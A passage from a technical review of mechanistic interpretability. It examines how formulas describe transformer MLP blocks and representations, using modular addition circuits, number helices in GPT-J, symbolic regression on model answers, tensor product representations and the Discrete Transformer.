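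Q has a short description only if it has approximately low rank, meaning that all but a few of its eigenvalues are close to zero. Two eigenvectors and their eigenvalues take 2 × 1,537 = 3,074 numbers, compared with 1.18 million for the full matrix. Those numbers describe only one output direction, which someone has to choose.

Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They tested language models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 means that the formula explains 56% of the variance. These correlations were measured only on inputs where the feature is active, so they do not show whether the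 short formula stays near zero on other inputs.

The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. On one layer, training it for 16 times as many steps raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Low rank evidently depends as much on choosing good output directions as on the block itself. The autoencoder learns those directions from data, so the interpretation does not come from the weights alone.

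### From SwiGLU to bilinear

Removing the gate's nonlinearity seems to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained small models on the same stories and reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time instead of equal data, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Riggs, in *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between the two kinds of block.

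Deployed models still use gated blocks, however. One experiment suggests that these can be converted to bilinear ones by further training, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states that getting a bilinear block requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues gradually made the gates in TinyLlama-1.1B linear by replacing SiLU(z) with z/(1 + e^(−βz)) and lowering β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens. At β = 0 the gate is z/2, so every MLP block is bilinear, and therefore an exact quadratic. After another 280 million tokens of training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy given the same training with its original gates. This is a rise of about 5% in perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking.

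However, the quadratic describes the retrained model rather than the original TinyLlama, because retraining changed the weights. There is only weak support for treating a SwiGLU block as bilinear while keeping its weights the same. In *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, guydar proves that if a direction x has a strong effect in the bilinear version, then either x or −x has at least half that effect in the SwiGLU block. The proof lets the input grow without limit, so that every gate is fully open or fully closed, but normalisation keeps real inputs small. The SwiGLU block may also respond to strong directions that the bilinear version lacks.

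## A small transformer whose block follows a known formula: modular addition

For at least one small transformer, researchers know both a short formula for what the MLP block mainly computes and how the weights produce it. Yip and colleagues worked this out for a one-layer model trained to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 divided by 59 leaves a remainder of 11.

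The model reads two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and gives a score to each of the 59 possible answers c. Its vectors have 128 entries, and its MLP block has 512 ReLU neurons. Yip and colleagues fixed the attention weights, so attention can only average what it reads from a and b. They trained the model on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, and it learned to add all 3,481 correctly.

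### Adding numbers by averaging points on a circle

The trained model represents each number as a point on each of several circles. On a given circle, the number a is at (cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πm/59 and the frequency m is a whole number. With m = 12, each number is 12/59 of a turn beyond the one before it. The main model uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

The obvious way to add two numbers on a circle is to add their angles, but this requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(ka + kb) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. They found that models with fixed attention use a different method, the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint's horizontal coordinate is

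½(cos ka + cos kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2)

and its vertical coordinate is the same with a sine as the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies in the direction k(a + b)/2, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. The MLP block has to double this angle. Doubling gives k(a + b), the position of the answer, and it doesn't matter if the midpoint was on the opposite side, because half a turn doubled is a full turn.

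On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, the position of 1.

One circle then gives answer c the score

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The second factor is largest when c is the correct sum, but on a single circle the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 99.4% of the correct answer's score. Four circles separate the answers much better. If all four count equally and a = b, the correct answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 1.89.

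The first factor makes the algorithm weak when a and b are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and every score shrinks, to as little as 2.7% of its full size. Other circles can compensate, because the same two numbers are usually not opposite there. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a trained model, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

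### How the neurons double an angle

Each neuron works mainly with one frequency. Apart from a constant, a neuron with phase φ (an angle set by its weights) receives the input

cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)

It applies ReLU and adds the result to the score of answer c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The first factor has the same size for every neuron on a circle, so we can leave it out for now.

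To find the total over many neurons, write θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ and δ = k(a + b − c). The output weight is then cos(2θ − δ), and the neuron contributes ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − δ). A Fourier series expresses a repeating function as a sum of waves, and for this ReLU it is

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/(3π)) cos 2θ − (2/(15π)) cos 4θ + …

Over a full turn, the product of two waves with different whole-number frequencies averages to zero. Only the cos 2θ term survives multiplication by cos(2θ − δ):

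∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − δ) dθ = (2/(3π)) · π cos δ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

If the omitted factor is negative, θ shifts by half a turn, which leaves 2θ and the result unchanged.

The model has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates this integral with a sum of rectangle areas, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width is proportional to the size of the neuron's weights.

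Suppose eight neurons have phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, and a + b and c are both 0. Only the neuron at 0° contributes, because each of the others has either a ReLU output or an output weight of zero. Its rectangle has height 1 and width 2π/8, so the sum is 0.785. The exact integral is 0.667, so the sum is 18% too high.

The derivation also predicts that any other activation function will work if applying it to cos θ produces a cos 2θ wave. Squaring does, since cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, but x and x³ produce only waves at odd multiples of θ. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar ReLU network to add modulo 23, then swapped its activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, about the level of guessing.

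### Evidence from the trained weights

For most neurons in the main model, a single frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in their inputs and more than 98% of the variance in their output weights. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, with an R² above 0.99 for frequency 12.

The phases cover the whole circle, but not evenly. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and a standard deviation of 0.049. The sum would be off by about 0.1% if the 116 phases were evenly spaced, and typically by around 30% if they were random and equally weighted. The actual error was 3% to 5% across the four frequencies, so training balanced the phases and weights much better than chance would.

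Yip and colleagues trained 150 more models from different random starting points, and the formula describes many of the 151 well, but not all. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the doubled phase held with an R² above 0.9 at every frequency, and in 54 of the 100, the phases were roughly evenly spread.

He and colleagues explain why training doubles the phase. Early in training, the gradient raises or lowers a neuron's output weight for c depending on how active the neuron is on pairs that sum to c. Because of the cos 2θ wave, that activity varies with c as cos(kc + 2φ), so the output weights come to vary in the same way. They prove that the phases align for networks with a squared activation function and small initial weights, and observe the same alignment with ReLU.

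### A proof that does not try every input

Yip and colleagues used the integral to bound the block's error without running it on all pairs. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, so they focused on the |x|/2 part, whose curve never has a slope steeper than 2. At a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve can therefore differ from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. They needed only the positions and widths of the rectangles to add up these worst cases, and the total holds for every a, b and c. They also added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled.

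| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from trying every input | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved upper bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the exact integral, so a formula that always returned zero would have an error of 100%. The bounds are below 100%, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Much of the gap comes from the method, which assumes that the error from every rectangle is as large as possible and in the same direction. Even 116 evenly spaced neurons would have a bound of about 10%, a hundred times their actual error.

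The bounds are too loose to prove that the model adds correctly. If the four circles count equally and a = b, the bounds allow each answer's total score to be off by 1.4. The correct answer might then score only 2.6, while a wrong answer could score 3.3. The bounds also leave out the x/2 part of ReLU, the neurons' weaker frequencies and the information that bypasses the block.

The idea of measuring an explanation by the proof it makes possible comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than trying every input but guarantees nearly the same accuracy. Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers without MLP blocks, trained to find the largest of four numbers:

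| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check each path through the model separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use an account of what each path does | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they have to use worst-case error bounds for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that these bounds compound from one component to the next, even when the actual errors are small. This is a serious obstacle for a model with dozens of layers.

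### What a curve fit would have missed

Choosing a formula only by its fit to the model's scores would have given the wrong account of the block. The clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, explains 98% of the variance in the scores, while the pizza formula explains 86%. When Yip and colleagues isolated the contribution of the |x|/2 part of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

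The difference comes from a weaker second wave in most neurons' inputs, with twice the main frequency. This wave already has the doubled angle, so it can pass through the x/2 part of ReLU. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are almost opposite on the circle, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term raises the correct answer's score where the pizza algorithm is weak. The total then looks like the output of the clock algorithm, although the block does not multiply its inputs. Given only the scores, a program such as PySR would probably have returned the clock formula, because it is shorter and more accurate.

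### Beyond addition modulo 59

The explanation depended on features of the task that language lacks. The researchers knew which function the model had learned, and because the numbers are cyclic, waves were a natural choice of variables. They could also order the neurons by phase, so that neighbours have similar curves and their sum approximates an integral. There were only 3,481 possible inputs, so they could check every step on all of them. In a language model, nobody knows in advance what function a block should compute, many neurons respond to unrelated things, and there are far too many inputs to check. Yip and colleagues describe their approach as "highly labour intensive" and expect that it would need automated tools to be practical.

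The same mechanism appears in other models trained on arithmetic. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues from hundreds of trained networks that models with ordinary attention also average the two points, so the clock and pizza models may share one method. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a neuron in the second layer of a transformer trained on a more complex arithmetic task follows the predicted wave almost exactly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of the result in which a and b have separate random phases and the output phase is their sum. The probability that such a network adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that similar waves occur in pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

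Proofs of this kind have also worked for an operation other than addition. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters. Their explanation led to a proof that ran about three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. In many of the networks with no guarantee, the researchers found that the weights did not match their explanation, so the failed proofs exposed gaps in it.

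For language models, the guarantees are much weaker. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) attempts such a proof for a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and gets a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove bounds on the difference between MLP blocks and simpler replacements in GPT-2 and similar models. Their bounds apply to one layer at a time and only to inputs close to a given sentence, such as versions with synonyms. The bounds are looser in later layers, where a direct search for bad inputs also found larger errors.

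## Formulas that hold inside language models on narrow tasks

The transformer that adds modulo 59 learned only that task. Language models trained on ordinary text can also add numbers and rearrange sentences, and researchers have found formulas for vectors in the residual stream on a few such tasks. Others have fitted formulas to the answers a model writes. None of these formulas replaces an MLP block, but the formulas for vectors name the variables a block works with, which the equations for Qwen2.5-1.5B did not do.

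### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They focused on GPT-J because its MLP blocks have no gates.

All three models read a number of this size as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer and split them into waves with a Fourier transform. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. From 0 to 99, the direction of greatest variation also rose almost in a straight line. They added a wave with period 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and combined everything into one formula for the vector of the number a:

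h(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = (a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

B(a) has nine entries, and the matrix C maps them to a vector as long as the model's hidden state. With only one period, the points (a, cos, sin) would form a coil like a spring, which is why the shape is called a helix.

On each circle, the angle of a sum is the total of the two angles. For 17 + 25:

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 25 | Total | Property of the answer, 42 |
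|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | last two digits 42 |

In full, B(42) = (42, 1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, 0.31, 0.95, −0.88, 0.48). Only the first entry distinguishes 42 from 142, because all four periods divide 100 and the circles therefore give both numbers the same values.

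The formula needs far fewer values than the vectors it describes. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries each, so a table for the numbers 0 to 99 would hold 409,600 values, while C holds 36,864.

### Testing the helix with activation patching

A formula can fit a model's vectors closely even if the model makes no use of the pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for use with activation patching, which moves a vector from one run of the model into another:

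1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as 17 + 25, and save the vector for 17 at some layer.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as 60 + 25, and note the score it gives to 42.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the saved vector in place of the vector for 60, and note how much the score of 42 rises.

A large rise means that the vector contains the information about 17 that later layers need. To test the helix, the researchers inserted C B(17) instead of the saved vector. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts, all of which the model answers correctly.

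The table gives the rise at the best layer for the full vector and for three approximations with nine terms each:

| Task | Full vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
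| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the full vector's effect and PCA achieves 74%. The scores are logarithmic, so the gaps are larger in terms of probability. The full vector raises the answer's score by 8.34, which makes the answer about 4,190 times as likely relative to any token whose score stays the same, while the helix's rise of 7.21 makes it about 1,350 times as likely.

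PCA reproduces at least as much of the variation in these vectors as any nine-term linear fit, including the helix, but the helix preserves the answer better. This is direct evidence from a language model that variance is a poor guide to what later layers use. The PCA step in the equations for Qwen2.5-1.5B is weak for the same reason.

Two controls support the result. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, and removing the helix's directions from the vector hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

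PCA does better than the helix on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix, so the circles seem to add little there. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the vectors may contain further structure that other tasks rely on.

### What the MLP blocks contribute

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt. MLP blocks then do most of the computation. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP blocks produced 95% of the effect of patching all of them.

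The blocks in layers 14 to 18 appear to build the helix for a + b. Their outputs fit that helix better with each layer, and they affect the answer mainly through later layers. The outputs of the blocks in layers 19 to 27 fit the helix less well but raise the answer's score more directly, so these blocks seem to translate the helix into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a formula to the input of individual neurons, before the activation function:

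input = sum over t = a, b and a + b of [ c_t t + Σ_T c_(T,t) cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T) ]

where T again takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. They did this for the 4,587 neurons that mattered most, 1% of the total, and held all other neurons at their average. With the formulas supplying the neurons' inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

This covers only what enters the neurons, and the activation function and output weights are still GPT-J's own, so it is not a formula for an MLP block. It is also long, with 27 constants per neuron and about 124,000 across the whole set.

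The step from separate helices for a and b to a helix for a + b is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the Clock algorithm and suspect that the blocks multiply the coordinates of a and b, but they could not isolate that computation. The pizza algorithm also ends with a + b on a circle, and in the transformer that adds modulo 59, a close fit to the clock formula was misleading. A helix for a + b on the last token is therefore good evidence that GPT-J computes the sum, but weak evidence of the method it uses.

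The account is also less certain for the other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect on the answer, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to the model's gated MLP blocks. A model such as Gemma 2, which reads each digit as a separate token, must need a further procedure to combine them.

### One algorithm or many heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues give a rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise it, language models do arithmetic with heuristics that specific neurons implement, not with a definite algorithm. Each heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows down the answer without determining it. For example, a neuron might favour answers ending in certain digits. If models do arithmetic with a collection of such rules, there may be no short formula for how they do it.

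The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron's input might be cos(2π(a + b − 2)/10), which is 1 if the sum a + b ends in 2, 0.81 if it ends in 1 or 3, and 0.31 if it ends in 0 or 4. For every other last digit the input is negative, and the activation function mostly suppresses it. Someone who studied this neuron alone would call it a heuristic for sums ending in 0 to 4, while someone who fitted many neurons at once would see that they all read from the same circle.

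They disagree about how much the neurons have in common. The patching results show that the neurons share a small set of variables, which would be unexpected if they followed a collection of unrelated rules. But the neuron formulas lose about a quarter of the performance, and nobody has found the rule that combines the variables. These results fit separate heuristics over shared variables as well as they fit a single algorithm.

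### Formulas fitted to a model's answers

Tan and colleagues studied only a language model's inputs and outputs. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the 1s in a string of 1s and 0s, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Its replies could be up to 250 tokens long and often included worked steps. A short program extracted a number from each reply, and PySR then searched for a formula that gives this number from the numbers in the question.

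For multiplication, the result was not ab but

b (a + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin a))

Tan and colleagues interpret such formulas as showing that the model has learned operations that are mostly correct but have systematic errors. They report that, for every task except counting, the correct equation was on the Pareto front (PySR's list of the best formula at each complexity) but PySR did not select it.

SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations*, a demo whose constants match the published formulas for multiplication and temperature, prints the full lists. These are four of the 16 formulas for addition, fitted to 50 pairs of numbers:

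| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3 | 8,858 | 1.42 |
| a + b + 1/(0.854 − 0.0124a) | 10 | 1,657 | 1.57 |
| PySR's choice, which includes a sine | 22 | 916 | 0.09 |
| The most accurate formula | 30 | 752 | 0.03 |

The choice fits the rule used in SymTorch's pruning demo, which limits the loss to 1.5 times the lowest, here 1,127. That limit excluded a + b despite its high score. Choosing by score alone would not have selected a + b either, because the second formula scores higher.

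The second formula's extra term was apparently fitted to a single wrong answer, 600 too low, that the model gave to a sum beginning with 69. The term is −598 at a = 69, but 93 at a = 68 and between −3 and 0 for every a above 100. Adding it lowered the average squared error by 7,201, or 360,072 in total over the 50 pairs, which is almost exactly 600². The rest of the error of a + b is about what eight answers wrong by 100 would produce.

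Multiplication shows the same pattern. Several formulas on the list have a spike at a single pair, 933 × 982, for which the program seems to have recorded roughly 1,000 instead of 916,206. This one value accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared error of the correct formula, ab. The published formula contains a sine because sin 933 is close to 1.66/31.3.

An error that large may come from the extraction code rather than from the model. In the one temperature reply that the demo prints in full, the model correctly converts 30 °C to 86 °F. The demo's extraction code returns 54 for that reply, which is the first number directly after an equals sign.

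For temperature, the demo lists only one linear formula with a constant term, 2.08x + 19.07. The correct formula is 1.8x + 32, so the form is right but the constants are wrong, probably because a few bad values skewed the fit. PySR instead chose a formula with spikes near 52, 130 and 169 degrees. The version that Tan and colleagues print seems to contain a copying error, since it converts 30 °C to about 32 °F.

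Counting is the only task where the model itself seems to have failed often. The demo used 25 strings of four binary digits, although the paper describes strings of six. The average recorded answer was 2.92, while random strings of four digits contain two 1s on average. The formula PySR chose has seven constants, and only 16 four-digit strings exist, so a close fit means little. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to theorems about transformers' inability to count exactly, but those theorems concern strings of any length and can't explain errors on strings of four digits.

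Even with clean data, such formulas would reveal little about the mechanism. A model that adds column by column, one that looks up memorised sums and one that rotates a helix would all yield the formula a + b wherever their answers are correct. Their errors might distinguish them, but errors of exactly 100 or 600 are mistakes in a single digit. A formula made of sums, products and sines of whole numbers cannot represent individual digits. The model also wrote out its steps in words, so each answer came from dozens of passes through every layer.

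### Fillers and roles

Representing a sentence raises a problem that representing a single number doesn't, because word order matters. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test the tensor product representation, a solution that Smolensky proposed in 1987.

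This representation treats a sentence as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and their roles are subject, verb and object. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r.

Suppose the fillers are cats = (1, 2), chase = (3, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 0, 0), verb = (0, 1, 0) and object = (0, 0, 1). Each product then puts the filler in the column for its role, and the sum of the three products is

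| Sentence | Subject column | Verb column | Object column |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |

The two sentences now have different representations, whereas adding the fillers alone gives (4, 3) for both. McCoy and colleagues write the model's vector as

W (Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the table into a vector of the model's length. After that step, nobody could see the columns in the list of numbers, but a linear calculation can still recover which filler has which role.

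Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a researcher's guess about the fillers and roles. It then trains the vectors f and r, along with W and b, so that the equation's output matches the model's own vectors as closely as possible. To test the equation, they substitute its output for the model's vectors and check whether the model still gives the right output.

The equation worked almost perfectly on small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters when its roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. Average accuracy was 97.3% for one combination of network and task and above 99% for the other 11. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than this 21-role scheme despite having more parameters.

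### Results on seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next analysed Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked at the vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, where information about the preceding words might collect. For each layer they examined, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words from this vector, then gave it the equation's output in place of the vector. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right.

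| Text before the full stop | Accuracy from the model's vector | Accuracy from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of three to five nouns | typically above 85% | similar |
| Sentences with varied grammar | typically above 50% | often much higher |

In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy on the varied sentences was 71% using the model's vector and 96% using the equation. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has an approximate version of the structure and the equation has a clean one. That is plausible, but the equation also receives the exact words and positions, so it can restore details that the model's vector has blurred. Because it is more accurate than the model's vector, the equation is an idealisation of the model rather than a faithful copy.

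These tests measure what a newly trained decoder can read from the vectors. McCoy and colleagues also tested whether a language model itself uses the structure, giving GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the model's vectors at every token in the varying part of each prompt, in all 25 layers, and let it write its answer. GPT-OSS normally scores 76% on syllogisms, 94% on turning sentences into the passive, and above 96% on the other four tasks. With the best set of roles, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, on arithmetic.

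### What the equation replaces

The equation stands in for a representation on chosen inputs, not for an MLP block on all text. It takes words and roles, which a hand-written program assigns, and directly produces the vector at a given layer. A surrogate for an MLP block would instead have to compute an output from whatever vector enters the block. The equation is undefined if a word has no filler vector or its position has no role.

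It also leaves much of the model's computation in place, since GPT-OSS still runs all its attention layers and MLP blocks on each token of the answer. For the arithmetic task, the form of the equation suggests that it represents the problem and that these layers calculate the answer. When the structure of the expression is fixed, the equation adds up one contribution from each number, so no direction in its output can equal a × b for all a and b. It also could not produce a helix for a + b, because cos(a + b) contains products of terms in a and b.

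The equation is also long. McCoy and colleagues used filler vectors of length 100 and role vectors of length 50 for GPT-OSS, whose vectors have 2,880 entries. W therefore has 2,880 × 100 × 50 = 14.4 million entries per layer, or 360 million over 25 layers. A reader can understand the equation's structure and predict how it treats a new sentence, but not by reading W's entries.

### Edits and unseen combinations

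The structure allows precise edits. To change one word, McCoy and colleagues subtract the contribution of the old filler-role pair from the model's own vectors and add that of the new pair. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. If an edit changes the 3 to an 8, the model should answer −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time.

Edits can also change a word's role in a sentence. When an edit moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model usually behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked for 98.0% of adjectives and 89.2% of prepositional phrases in the task of putting sentences into the present tense. The average success rate across 31 types of edit on the six tasks was 90.3%.

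Editing only the word's own vector worked almost as well for changes of filler, but much less well for changes of role. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while information about structure is spread over the tokens that follow.

The equation could fit well and still be a lookup table, with one learned vector for "cats as subject", another for "cats as object" and so on, and no general way of combining a word (the filler) with a role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some filler-role pairs when they trained the equation, for example every list with C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If the model had no systematic way of combining fillers and roles, the equation could match n unfamiliar fillers to n empty places only by chance. It would be right once in n! attempts, or one in six for three fillers.

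The equation did far better than this for the full-stop vectors of all seven models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, which also had the largest drop in accuracy. GPT-OSS's vectors for numbers in an expression may contain partial results or other interactions between the numbers, which a sum of separate contributions can't represent.

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that a simple program could solve perfectly and generated the inputs from templates, using words that are single tokens in GPT-OSS. They also supplied the roles themselves, and a working set of roles may contain more information than the model uses. Ordinary text has idioms, ambiguous phrases and words whose role is a matter of degree, and nobody has yet written a set of roles that covers it.

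## Networks designed so that formulas can be read from them

PySR recovered force laws from graph networks, but nobody has shown that its formulas for language-model blocks are more than a rough fit. Its search may be too weak, or ordinary blocks may be hard to describe with formulas because each neuron takes hundreds of unnamed inputs and each output combines thousands of neurons. One way to find out which is to apply PySR to a network with a different design.

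### A transformer with named numbers

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, a small transformer designed so that formulas can be read from it. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, which starts with the input at each position. Each module appends a new number to the list, whereas modules in an ordinary transformer add to the existing entries. Every number therefore keeps its own name, such as V0 for the input and V1 for the output of the first attention head.

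Each module also has to choose which numbers it reads. Early in training it reads a mixture of the whole list. Zhang and colleagues then gradually lower a setting called the temperature, which pushes each choice towards a single entry. The two kinds of module do different work:

- An attention head copies one number from the current position or an earlier one, without changing it.
- A sub-MLP reads two numbers at its own position, passes them through a small hidden layer and returns one number.

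The prediction is a weighted sum of the final list.

To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues first check whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as always copying from the previous position or from the largest recent value. They then run PySR on each sub-MLP. Each sub-MLP has only two inputs and one output, so PySR can find exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂. Finally, they work backwards from the prediction, replacing each intermediate value with its formula until only the inputs remain.

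In one task, the network reads a string of bits and reports whether the last two differ. The extracted program copies the previous bit twice, as V1 and V2, and then computes

V3 = 3.57 (V0 − 0.41)(V1 − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56 V3 + 0.17 V0 + 0.07 V1 + 0.10 V2

Multiplying this out with V2 = V1 gives 0.99 V0 + 0.99 V1 − 2.00 V0·V1, plus a constant of less than 0.01. Up to rounding, this is a + b − 2ab for bits a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A reader could have learned very little from the formula for V3 alone.

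### Successes and failures

Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, including running totals, logical operations on bits and simple mechanics. The programs extracted from it reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 tasks. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, solved 21 but can't handle continuous values. The Discrete Transformer also yielded accurate programs for five continuous tasks, such as a damped oscillation.

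The four failures seem to have started in the networks, not in the search:

| Task | Accuracy of the program | Squared error of the program | Training loss of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary division by 3 | 67% | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% | 112 | 112 |
| Balanced brackets | 98% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Binary addition | 99% | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The program's error is almost the same as the network's in each case, so PySR probably reproduced the behaviour of a network that hadn't fully learned the task. Zhang and colleagues note that because their modules read so few values, the network may need more layers to carry information along a longer sequence. For a running total, the network can avoid this by reading its own previous answer and adding the next number. Long division also needs the remainder, which doesn't appear in the previous answer.

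Success on every test input doesn't mean that the program states the rule. For a running total modulo 3, let s be the previous answer plus the next number. The extracted program is then approximately

0.155s + 0.90 − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53)

If both numbers are 0, 1 or 2, their sum s can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. For these sums the formula rounds to 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, all correct. At s = 5 it gives 1.33, but the remainder is 2. PySR found a curve through five points, and a reader would not recognise the rule "keep the remainder" in it.

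The tasks also suited the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out rules that PySR's operators can't express, such as checking for palindromes. The number of inputs per sub-MLP matters too. When each sub-MLP had two inputs, a two-layer network failed to learn the parity of the last three bits, with a typical error of 0.47, hardly better than always answering 0.5. With three inputs, the error was almost zero. Training missed a solution in the two-input case, since the sub-MLPs could have computed the parity in two steps, one per layer.

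### Programs from ordinary transformers

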